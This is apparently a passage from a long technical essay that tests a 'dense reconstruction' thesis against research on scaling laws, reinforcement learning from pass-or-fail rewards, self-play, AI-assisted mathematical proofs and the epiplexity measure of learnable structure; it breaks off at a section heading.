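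The sizes of the groups give a rough test of the third assumption. Across six Pythia models, the loss fell as model size increased, with an exponent of 0.083, which implies frequencies proportional to k^−1.083. The group sizes fell more steeply, with an exponent of about −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and consider −1.24 compatible with −1.083.

I think this agreement is very weak evidence. After subtracting 1, the group sizes imply a loss exponent α of 0.24, which is three times the measured value, and the uncertainty of 0.2 allows anything from 0.04 to 0.44. The same method gave about −1.1 for the 500 parities, where the true exponent was −1.4. The groups are better evidence that a model reuses the same machinery for related predictions than that the uses follow any particular power law.

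### Do the exponents match?

The quanta model predicts that loss falls more slowly with additional data than with additional parameters, because the data exponent, α/(α+1), is always smaller than the parameter exponent, α. Kaplan and colleagues measured both exponents for language models in 2020 and found the opposite, 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters. With a parameter exponent of 0.076, the quanta model predicts a data exponent of 0.071.

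The exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues measured in 2022 fit the theory better. They found 0.34 for parameters, from which the theory predicts 0.25 for data, and they measured 0.28. Their results may differ from Kaplan's partly because Kaplan's team assumed that the loss would eventually fall to zero when fitting their curves, while Hoffmann's allowed for a minimum above zero. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many studies and concluded that the results were too messy to confirm or contradict their theory. Their model also treats parameters and data as separate limits on the number of quanta, although in practice larger networks learn more from the same data.

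The loss on individual tokens raises a more basic problem. If each token depended on one quantum, its loss should drop suddenly once models become large enough. Michaud and colleagues found some tokens like this, but on most the loss fell gradually across several model sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on many quanta, much as many genes influence a person's height. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because both sudden and gradual drops then fit it. The sudden drops could also be noise, since the team had only one training run for each model size.

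The paper calls the idea that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest assumption" and acknowledges that a theory of smooth improvement might be simpler.

### Finer approximation instead of more skills

Sharma and Kaplan explain power-law scaling without separate skills. They treat a network as approximating one smooth function on data that vary in d independent ways. If a network with N parameters divides the range of possible data into about N small regions, the width of each region is proportional to N^(−1/d). A straight-line approximation to a smooth curve has an error proportional to the square of the width, so the squared error is proportional to N^(−4/d), which is also a power law. An exponent of 0.076 would mean that text varies in about 53 independent ways.

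On this view, larger models make the same predictions more precisely, so we should expect gradual improvement on each token. Abilities that appear suddenly are harder to explain this way, although a small improvement at every step of a long calculation can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

Brill tries to combine the two accounts in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*. The model borrows from percolation theory, the study of how randomly connected points form clusters. Depending on the conditions, the data form either many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law or one dominant structure with few dimensions. The clusters behave like quanta, while networks must approximate the dominant structure more and more finely. Both cases produce power laws in model size and amount of data. Brill tested the theory with networks trained on simulated clusters and plans to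 apply it to language models. The work shows how both accounts could be right about different data, but does not establish which of them describes text.

### Frequent is not the same as easy

The dense reconstruction thesis cites the quanta model as a reason to think that language contains skills of graded difficulty. But the model's quanta differ in frequency, not difficulty. All 500 parities in Michaud and colleagues' experiment depended on three of 100 bits. The networks learned the rarest parity last only because they had so few examples of it, and would have learned it first if it had been the most common.

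In real text, how rare a task is often doesn't match how hard it is to learn. The capital of a small island state is rarely mentioned but easy to learn, since a model only has to store one association. A parity of 50 bits would remain practically unlearnable even if it appeared on every page. A smoothly falling loss is therefore no evidence that tasks are graded in difficulty, because equally hard, unrelated tasks can also produce it if some appear more often than others.

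A staircase of tasks also requires that earlier skills help with later ones, which they don't in the basic quanta model. That model implies that removing the middle 200 parities would make networks learn the rarest ones sooner, since these would make up more of the data, whereas removing the middle of a staircase makes its top much harder to reach. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that quanta may form a hierarchy in which some depend on others. This version would support the thesis much better, but their formulas assume that frequency alone determines the order of learning.

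There is some evidence that networks learn simpler patterns first for reasons other than frequency. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose, Pope and colleagues made artificial images that matched real ones only in simple statistics, such as the average value of each pixel and the correlations between pairs of pixels. Image classifiers did well on these early in training and lost the ability later, as they came to rely on more complicated patterns. The team also edited images of one class to give them the simple statistics of another, and networks early in training classified the edited images as the other class.

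Every photograph contains both the simple and the complicated statistics, so frequency cannot explain why networks learn the simple ones first. Language models also start with simple patterns, such as how often each word occurs and which words tend to follow one another. In language, however, the effects of simplicity and frequency are harder to separate, because any particular pair of words occurs more often than a longer sequence that contains it. The order alone does not show that a network needs the simple statistics to learn the complicated ones. Marion and Wu found no such progression across noise levels in image generators, so the order is not universal.

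### Setting the difficulty by breaking code

*Breakpoint* (2025), by Hariharan, Girit and colleagues, creates code-repair tasks of graded difficulty. It corrupts one or more functions in a working program and uses the program's own tests to check a model's repair. The researchers can make a task harder by choosing a function with more complicated logic or one that many other parts of the program depend on, or by corrupting several connected functions at once.

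On more than 900 of these tasks, the success rates of leading models at the time ranged from 55% on the easiest to zero on the hardest. The researchers set the difficulty before measuring how often models succeeded, which comes close to the advance measurement of density that would make the thesis testable. The corrupted functions also depend on one another, unlike the 500 parities. But *Breakpoint* tests only finished models. It shows that engineers can build software tasks of graded difficulty, but not how hard a task a model could learn to solve if it trained on them with only a pass or fail result for each.

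## Learning from sparse rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model only on pass or fail results, with no partial credit. Developers use it to turn base models into systems that solve hard problems in mathematics and programming. According to the dense reconstruction thesis, partial credit is part of what makes learning possible, but this method works without it.

### From a mark to a change in the weights

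Most of the experiments on this question use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each problem, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of attempts, say eight, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program calculates each attempt's advantage, which is how much better it did than the group's average:

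$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

4. Training raises the probability of every token in the attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others.

Here r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ_r is the standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts are right, each gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. All the tokens in an attempt share the same advantage, so training reinforces any mistakes in a correct attempt as much as the step that solved the problem.

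Sampling tokens at random gives a pass-or-fail score a slope. In the one-parameter example, an all-or-nothing loss gave gradient descent no slope to follow because the output missed the target every time. A model that samples its answers has some probability P of being right, and P changes smoothly with the weights. If a single number controls P through an S-shaped logistic curve, the slope is P(1 − P). That is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.001 when it succeeds once in a thousand, so learning starts about 250 times more slowly in the second case.

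In practice, learning may not start at all. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every attempt in a group fails, the average reward is 0 and so is every advantage. The problem then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, this happens in more than 99% of groups of eight, so the model rarely gets a reward signal from the problems it most needs to learn from.

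### Bits per attempt

Information theory puts a limit on how much a pass or fail result can tell. To someone who already knows that the model succeeds with probability P, one result conveys on average

$$H(P) = -P\log_2 P-(1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when P is 1/2, 0.47 when it is 1/10, and 0.011 when it is 1/1,000. A success at the lowest of these rates is worth about 10 bits, but the failures that surround it are worth almost nothing.

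In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a hard problem can run to 6,000 tokens and yield at most one bit of feedback. In pretraining, each token has its own right answer, so if the average surprisal is 3 bits per token, a text of the same length supplies 18,000 bits. Many of these are useless, such as those that record the name a novelist happened to pick, whereas the single bit of feedback concerns exactly what the developer wants. Even so, the gap is large enough to explain why reinforcement learning from random weights is hopeless for most language tasks.

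On-policy distillation, which the company Thinking Machines Lab described in 2025, gives graded feedback on a model's own attempts. A student model writes an attempt, and a stronger teacher model calculates the probability it would have given each token that the student chose. The score for a token x is

$$\ln p_{\text{teacher}}(x)-\ln p_{\text{student}}(x)$$

Suppose the student writes a minus sign, to which it gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives 0.01. The score is −3.9, which shows where the student went wrong. A token to which the teacher gives 0.6 and the student 0.5 scores +0.18. Training on these scores brings the student's predictions closer to the teacher's in the situations the student reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes.

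This signal is dense, but the target is another model's probabilities, so the method does not reconstruct real data. It also needs a teacher that is already better at the task, so it cannot explain how the best models acquired their abilities.

### Does training add abilities or bring them out?

According to *dense reconstruction is the scaffold of machine learning*, reinforcement learning amplifies patterns from pretraining once the right actions are fairly likely. Yue and colleagues supported a version of this view in 2025 using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Cai and colleagues report that Yue's team found standard reinforcement learning often raises pass@1 but not pass@k for large k, which it sometimes lowers.

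If a model solves a problem with probability P, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − P)^k. Suppose a base model solves each problem in a test 5% of the time. After training, it solves 60% of the problems half the time and never solves the rest. Its average success rate on one attempt (pass@1) has risen from 5% to 30%. With 64 attempts per problem, however, the base model solves 96% of the problems and the trained model only 60%. The base model overtakes the trained model at about 18 attempts.

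Cai and colleagues found a milder form of this in their own experiments. Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, standard reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. The training evidently made the models more reliable without widening the range of problems they could solve.

But pass@k at large k may overstate a base model's ability, because some of the correct answers that appear only after many attempts could be lucky guesses. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common source of test problems, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would get a problem right at least once in 256 attempts 23% of the time. Cai and colleagues mention studies that also assessed the reasoning and reached more favourable conclusions about reinforcement learning.

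Whether a base model "already could" solve a problem also depends on how many attempts it is allowed. A language model normally gives every token some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. The claim can therefore be false only if it specifies a realistic number of attempts. ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, reported that models trained for longer with reinforcement learning can solve some problems that the base model failed in extensive sampling. That result contradicts the idea that reinforcement learning never lets a model solve new problems, but it does not contradict Yue's finding about shorter runs.

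### From single steps to chains

Making each step of a multi-step task more reliable can produce an ability that looks new. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a problem with five steps. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). At 70% per step, it solves the problem 17% of the time.

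They tested this with four invented algebraic systems, one of them based on the moves of a Rubik's Cube. The models trained only on single operations, with 3,200 examples from each system, and then attempted problems that needed two to five operations in a row. Success on these problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. The models learned to do longer calculations from rewards for single steps alone. But because training maximised the average reward, some skills got worse while others improved.

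Wang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new abilities, but this depends partly on how they define "new". They count a problem as beyond a model if the model fails all 128 attempts, which is compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3%. At the 0.24% success rate of the five-step problem, a model would usually fail all 128 attempts but would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. Yue's team could therefore say the model already had an ability that Wang and colleagues call new. The experiment is more useful as evidence about ladders, because the models could practise steps at which they already sometimes succeeded.

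### Shortcuts in an invented grammar

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task in which they could check every step against known rules. The model has to shrink a string of letters to a single target letter, using rules that might turn *ae* into *c* or *bc* into *a*. They first trained a small Transformer on chains in which each step applied one rule, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for ending on the right letter in a valid format.

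The researchers made problems harder by making them longer. Each attempt could use at most 256 tokens. The easiest problems just fit within that limit if the model applied one rule at a time, and each further level needed one more step than the last. The base model made little headway on the harder ones, even with many attempts at each of the 16 problems per level:

| Difficulty | Base model, pass@64 | Base model, pass@1,024 |
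|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 0% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved hard problems within 16 attempts. Zero successes in 16,384 attempts at a level suggest an average success rate below about one in 5,500, so this test is much stricter than Wang's.

The model got around the length limit by learning shortcuts that combine steps. With the two rules above, *bae* becomes *bc* and then *a*, but the model learned to go from *bae* to *a* directly. At first it mostly improved at applying single rules. Combined steps became more common from about iteration 5,000 and overtook single ones at about iteration 12,500. By the end, the model was mostly reusing shortcuts it had found earlier. It had compressed its procedures because of the limit on length, not because it had to reconstruct data.

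Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a model to imitate its own successful attempts, a method called rejection fine-tuning. This is closer to reconstruction, because the model learns to reproduce complete texts token by token. It improved faster at first, then levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. GRPO avoids more of these because it also uses the failures. For any feature of an attempt, such as a particular shortcut, the change in a group is proportional to

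$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

where n of the G attempts succeed, and the feature appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and six failures. The result is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Rejection fine-tuning would copy it from the successful attempt. The failures contain information that imitation throws away.

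Nevertheless, the easier problems and the pretraining seem to have been essential. Sixty percent of the training problems were of the easiest kind, and the base model could solve half of those within 64 attempts. When the team varied the pretraining data, shortcuts emerged only if the model had learned to organise single steps into longer reductions. They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. After training, it found short valid solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before, and it used its shortcuts with new variable names.

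In practice, reinforcement learning does more than reweight complete solutions from the base model. The weaker claim that it builds new procedures from steps the base model already had could still be true.

### A small number of decisions

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the places where training changes what a model does. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

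The base model then wrote answers again, but with the trained model's preferred token substituted wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of positions and raised pass@1 to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain from training. The trained model always began its answers with the word "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin the same way, with no other changes, produced 35% of the gain.

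The base model wrote 96% of the text, but this supports the amplification view less strongly than it seems to. The mixed responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the remaining 4% amounts to some 250 borrowed tokens in each, and every one affects what comes after it. The base model could not make these choices itself. When the team used the base model's top choice at the same positions, pass@1 reached only 14.7%. Fixed rules for inserting reflective words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit either.

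The team also tested whether the base model only needed to favour its most likely solutions more strongly. A sampling method that does this gave no consistent gain on AIME, though it helped on easier problems. Reinforcement learning had taught the model something about which choices to make at particular points.

Training had also made the model's attempts less varied. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model only 61.4%. The comparison favours the mixture, which runs both models at every step. Still, the trained model evidently fails on some problems because it has become too repetitive, even though it can make the important choices.

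### Choosing problems of the right difficulty

A model gets no training signal from problems it always fails or always solves. A curriculum can keep training between these extremes. Cai and colleagues measured how many attempts a model needed to solve each problem, which comes close to measuring density in advance. They sorted the problems into five groups, from those the model typically solved at the first attempt to those it failed to solve in 256. They then chose a range that was hard but still included enough solvable problems, trained the model, and repeated the measurement.

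Over three rounds, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points compared with the base models, while standard reinforcement learning slightly lowered it. When a model failed most problems, the curriculum included easier ones, because training on the hardest problems alone would mostly have produced groups of attempts with no successes.

Each round also included a few solutions written by a teacher model, for ten problems near the edge of the model's ability and ten just beyond it. The model first trained to reproduce these solutions, then used reinforcement learning to make the new methods reliable, so the gain is not evidence for reinforcement learning alone. It fits the dense reconstruction thesis quite well, since a little reconstruction supplied methods that the model could not find by trial and error. But comparing only the complete method with standard training cannot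 separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the ordering.

### Self-play

The post acknowledges self-play as the exception, because it provides a dense training signal but reconstructs nothing. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play, starting from the rules and random moves.

A beginner gets more information from playing an opponent of equal strength, because the chance of winning stays near one half, where a result is most informative. A beginner who plays only against a champion might win one game in a thousand and receive 0.011 bits per game.

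AlphaZero also learned from more than the results of its games. Before each move, it searched through likely continuations, which usually led to a better choice than the network's initial move probabilities. The search gave every position a target probability for each move, and training shifted the network's probabilities towards these targets. Training also shifted the network's forecast of the winner towards the actual result. Learning from the search resembles on-policy distillation, with the network's own search as the teacher.

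Self-play therefore shows that rising difficulty can replace human data when there is an exact simulator and a matched opponent. In mathematics, a finished proof can be checked exactly, but there is no opponent that improves as the learner does. A model that set its own problems would have to judge which ones were just beyond its reach, and the thesis leaves open whether that skill would emerge.

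### Proofs of open problems

The post's example of a problem without a reconstruction signal is proving the Riemann hypothesis. The proof came in November 2026, much sooner than most people had expected. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050.

The public knows more about how such systems run than about how companies train them, but earlier competition results give some idea of the training. In 2024 DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad by combining a pretrained language model with search, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). A year later an OpenAI model solved five of six. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted by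 the programmer Simon Willison, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation when answering. His colleague Hsu told Scientific American that the model's thinking time had grown from minutes to hours.

The same general approach seems to have carried over to research. OpenAI states that its disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics or equipped to search through proof strategies. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the prompt for a later proof included an instruction to divide the work among as many as 64 agents. These systems had learned from human text before they learned from rewards. In their statements, the companies do not say how hard the training problems were or whether the models received credit for intermediate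 steps.

Anthropic's account of its August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis is the most detailed description of a run. Claude first tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of programs, made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the zeta function, and criticised one another's work. The staff member in charge was not a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement. Claude produced 31 million tokens over two sessions.

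This attempt did not prove the hypothesis, which says that all the zeros of a certain kind lie on one line, but it raised the proportion proved to lie there from 41.6% to 67.2%. So progress can be measured even on a problem that looks all-or-nothing. The measure is imperfect, because even a proof that the limiting proportion is 100% would leave room for exceptions.

The November proof depended more on its human guide, the mathematician Levent Alpöge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's example of a late contribution by Claude, involving theta lifts, a number theory construction that the proof applies repeatedly. Claude proposed a chain of length √X to estimate a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge's timeline runs from an OpenAI result on 6 October to the generalised hypothesis on 16 November, so he and Claude had intermediate results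 to build on.

Formal proof adds another source of feedback, because the proof checker Lean can accept or reject each lemma separately. Also in August, Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. By Anthropic's account, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and the agents wrote, checked and proved the intermediate statements. People had already proved the theorem, but at least for this kind of problem, models can create some of the checkable intermediate steps themselves.

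This evidence fits a broad version of the thesis, in which pretraining supplies the pieces and checkable steps let a model combine them. But the successes are a selected sample. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of ten new results in August, but that it did not say how many problems it had tried without success.

It is still unclear whether the proofs support the thesis as a theory of learning, because the thesis is about what changes a model's weights, whereas checks during a run help the model search. The thesis implies that models learn mainly from problems they already solve occasionally, so the developers could settle much of this by publishing how often their models solved each training problem before training on it.

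## Generalising outside the training distribution

People often give models tasks unlike anything in the training data, and the compression account has no theorem for these cases. The Occam bound applies only to new examples from the same source as the training examples. We can't infer from the length of a rule whether a pattern in that source also holds elsewhere.

### Short rules that disagree

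Suppose an online shop trains a model on past orders to work out which country's sales tax applies. The right answer is the country of delivery, but in every past order the billing address was in that country too. "Use the delivery country" and "use the billing country" are equally short rules that fit every order, so a two-part code gives them the same length. The rules give different answers when a customer sends a gift abroad. A million more orders with matching countries would not help the model choose between the rules, because both would fit those orders too.

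Sometimes the shorter rule is the wrong one. If a model is learning to recognise prime numbers from examples between 3 and 8, the primes it sees are 3, 5 and 7, which are also the only odd numbers in that range. The Python expression "n%2" picks out odd numbers and takes 24 bits, while a simple test for primes, "all(n%d for d in range(2,n))", takes 224 bits. With 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the Occam bound limits the generalisation gap to 0.10 for the odd-number rule and 0.28 for the prime rule, so the odd-number rule has the stronger guarantee. Both guarantees are correct, because neither rule makes a mistake between 3 and 8. But between 9 and 100, the odd-number rule labels 25 composite numbers as prime, starting with 9, and is wrong 27% of the time.

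A guarantee carries over if the new source produces the same cases in different proportions. If no case is more than c times as common in the new source as in the old one, the error rate on the new source is at most c times the error rate on the old one. But the number 9 never appears in the old source, so no value of c is large enough.

Similar differences appear in models that predict motion. *LaWM* (2026) compares many of them on the same tracked coordinates. On types of motion missing from the training data, models with built-in physical structure had errors of 0.375 to 0.436, slightly lower than the 0.439 to 0.488 of the rest. There was little sign of this difference in the standard setting, where most models had mean errors within 0.022 of one another.

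### What a limited learner can extract

If the length of a rule cannot show whether it will hold elsewhere, perhaps the training data can at least indicate how much a model has learned that it might reuse. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure of this. Epiplexity is the structural information that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They were responding to three statements that follow from classical information theory but seem to conflict with practice:

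- Deterministic calculation cannot create information. Yet AlphaZero filled megabytes of weights with knowledge of chess, starting from little more than the rules.
- The order of the data does not affect how much information they contain. Yet language models predict English better from left to right than in reverse, and multiplying two large primes is much easier than recovering them from their product.
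- A model that learns to match its data cannot learn more than the process that produced them. Yet to predict the culprit's name in a murder mystery, a model has to work it out from the clues, whereas the novelist could simply choose one.

The classical theory assumes a learner with unlimited computing power, which could factor any product or play out every game of chess. Finzi and colleagues instead consider only programs P that can calculate the probability of the data X, and generate samples, within a time limit T. Among these, they pick the one that gives the shortest two-part code:

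$$P^* = \arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\Big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

$$S_T(X)=|P^*|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P^*(X)}\big]$$

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. The epiplexity, S, is the length of the best program, and the time-bounded entropy, H, is the number of bits that remain unpredictable even with that program. Both depend on the time limit, so the same data can look random to one learner and structured to another.

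A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. Suppose it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. In classical terms, the output contains at most 256 bits of information. But without the seed, no feasible calculation can distinguish the output from coin tosses, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a learner limited to feasible calculations, the output has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. A language model trained on it would stay at a loss of one bit per binary digit.

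In Conway's Game of Life, a live cell on a grid survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. These short rules produce a lot of structure, including stable blocks, repeating patterns, and gliders that move one cell diagonally every four steps. A learner with enough computing time can predict the grid a thousand steps ahead by applying the rules a thousand times. A learner with less has to recognise the gliders and predict what happens when they collide, so it needs a longer program and extracts more structure from the same data.

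Finzi and colleagues found this effect in rule 54, a simpler system that updates a single row of cells, but they have not proved it for the Game of Life. They trained Transformers to predict the row 64 steps later. With more computing power, the models that predicted the final row directly reached higher epiplexity. Past a certain point, models that wrote out the row every four steps suddenly gave a shorter total description, and the estimated epiplexity dropped. These models had probably learned to apply the short rule repeatedly.

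Two other rules of the same kind gave different results. Rule 15 produced periodic patterns with little structure or randomness. Rule 30 produced data that was almost entirely random to the models, with no measurable structure. Whether a simple program produces useful training data or noise can therefore depend on small details of its rules.

A model can also learn a method that the process behind its data never used. In another experiment, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities, and a Transformer saw the sequences along with part of the table. The program looked up every probability, but the Transformer had to estimate the missing ones from earlier symbols. Its final loss matched the best possible loss from combining lookup with estimation. Epiplexity was higher when the Transformer saw part of the table than when it saw all or none of it, because it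 needed both methods only when part was missing.

### The area under the loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training. If the model learns from M pieces of data, $Z_0$ to $Z_{M-1}$, and $P_i$ is the model before it trains on piece i, the estimate is

$$S \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right)$$

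The area between the loss curve and the final loss measures how much a model had to learn. Suppose a model trains on five blocks of a million tokens each, with losses of 5, 4, 3.5, 3.2 and 3 bits per token. Taking 3 as the final loss, the area is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 3.7 million bits. If the loss on another dataset is 5 on the first block and 3 on the other four, the area is only 2 million bits, so that model had less to learn even though it ends at the same loss.

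The estimate is not rigorous because it subtracts one upper limit from another. A stricter method trains a student model on samples from a teacher model and counts the bits needed to describe those samples to someone who already has the student. This method usually gives a figure several times smaller but ranks datasets similarly.

The area is the same quantity as the regret, which Yang and colleagues found to be higher in image classifiers that generalised worse, whereas for epiplexity a higher value is supposed to be good. The two claims are compatible because Yang and colleagues compared models trained on the same kind of data, where a simpler model that fits equally well is preferable. Epiplexity is used to compare datasets, and a model that has to learn more from a dataset may have more to reuse.

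But the extra structure may be useless. Suppose someone replaced the answers in the addition table modulo 113 with fixed random numbers and trained a model on millions of lookups. The best model would store all 87,000 bits of the table, and all of them would count towards epiplexity. The rule for real addition takes 72 bits, so by this measure the arbitrary table has about 1,200 times as much structure. Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, whatever its content, and does not guarantee transfer to any particular task.

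### The same chess games in a different order

The most direct test of whether epiplexity helps with new tasks used records of chess games. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on the moves followed by the final position, and others on the final position followed by the moves. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but the reverse is much harder. With more compute, the models trained with the position first ended with higher loss but also higher epiplexity.

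The team then trained both kinds of model further on two new tasks. Both kinds did equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the models that had seen the position first were clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Both had learned from the same games, so the difference cannot be due to one kind having seen a wider range of positions.

A simpler explanation, though, is that the judging task resembled the format in which the position came first, since it presented a position and asked for a verdict. The other models had learned to write positions at the end of a game but had never had to read one. The supposedly richer training gave no advantage on the puzzles, which were presented as sequences of moves. A judging task that presented the moves instead of the position would help to separate the effect of structure from that of format.

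Finzi and colleagues also compared web text, chess games and small greyscale photographs, using 5 billion tokens of each. The photographs contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random to the models. Text had the most epiplexity and photographs the least. They estimated epiplexity at larger scales from published scaling laws. If the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks as $D^{-\beta}$, where $D$ is the number of tokens, and computing power is plentiful, epiplexity grows as $D^{1-\beta}$. Doubling the data then increases epiplexity by 65% for text (β = 0.28) and 35% for tiny images (β = 0.57).

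This may help explain why pretraining on text transfers more widely than pretraining on images, but text and photographs also differ in many other ways, including how much they overlap with the tasks people use to test transfer. Converting images into a smaller set of visual tokens increased their epiplexity, which fits Balestriero and LeCun's argument that reconstructing pixels uses capacity on unhelpful details.

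### Choosing and generating data by epiplexity

In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) used epiplexity during training. They first trained a separate model on each of five text sources. Models trained on sources with higher epiplexity tended to have better average scores on seven new tasks, with a correlation of 0.88, but five sources are too few to establish much.

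Their selection method, EpiSelect, fits a curve to the loss on each source and uses it to predict how much more there is to learn. If the sources did not affect one another, the expected gain in epiplexity from one more token would be

$$\alpha\,(L-\varepsilon)$$

where L is the current loss, ε is the level the curve is approaching, and α describes how fast it falls. The method then samples more text from sources with a larger expected gain. On a balanced collection of 30 sources, models with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 43.3% on ten tasks, against 42.8% for the best earlier method and 42.2% without selection. For models a tenth of that size, EpiSelect scored 39.5% and the earlier method 39.4%. The advantage is real at the larger size but modest.

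When data don't come in separate sources, a second method, EpiGen, trains one copy of GPT-2, a small language model, to generate text for training another copy, the learner. The generator is rewarded when training on its latest text lowers the learner's loss on all the text it has generated so far. Su and colleagues compared this reward with others, then trained each learner further on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

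| Text the learner trained on | Perplexity of the text under GPT-2 | Repeated four-token sequences | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no synthetic text | – | – | 73.9 |
| from an unchanged writer | 63.1 | 1.6% | 76.0 |
| rewarded for epiplexity | 58.2 | 0.7% | 76.7 |
| rewarded for being easy to predict | 5.8 | 46.8% | 75.9 |
| rewarded for progress on the latest text only | 169.7 | 0.2% | 76.3 |

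The epiplexity reward avoided both repetition and near-random text, as the theory implies. But even highly repetitive text raised the GLUE score by two points, so most of the improvement came from something other than epiplexity. The team acknowledges that the differences between rewards are small compared with the variation between runs. With random starting weights, the method gave essentially no improvement.

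### Orbits without gravity

A model can predict extremely well without learning much that it can reuse on other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* In the seventeenth century, Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a law of gravity that also covers falling apples and tides. Kepler's description and Newton's law give the same path for a single planet and differ only on other questions.

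The team simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

They then tested whether the model could easily learn something else that follows from Newton's laws. They trained it on 1% of the true forces on the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. The task was possible with so few examples, since a simple program given the true state of each system predicted the forces well from the two most similar known cases.

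Next, the team trained the model on forces from thousands of solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, none close to Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, which did not involve distance. For the program with the true state, the search found the correct law every time.

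Symbolic regression will return some formula for any set of bad predictions, so the strange formulas should not be read as laws inside the network. A stronger objection is that the simulated planets did not affect one another, so a planet's orbit gave no information about the planet's mass, which the force depends on. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two known forces from every test system. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and that model failed too.

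Models trained on lists of Othello moves nearly always chose legal moves. When researchers trained one to draw the board, it often got pieces wrong, though the wrong board often allowed the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests the model had recovered only as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move. But models that kept better track of the board did better on new tasks that depended on it, such as judging which player had more pieces.

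Vafa's claim in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* is only about whether models have made the step from prediction to understanding "so far", and it leaves open whether they could.

### Newton with two positions, Kepler with a hundred

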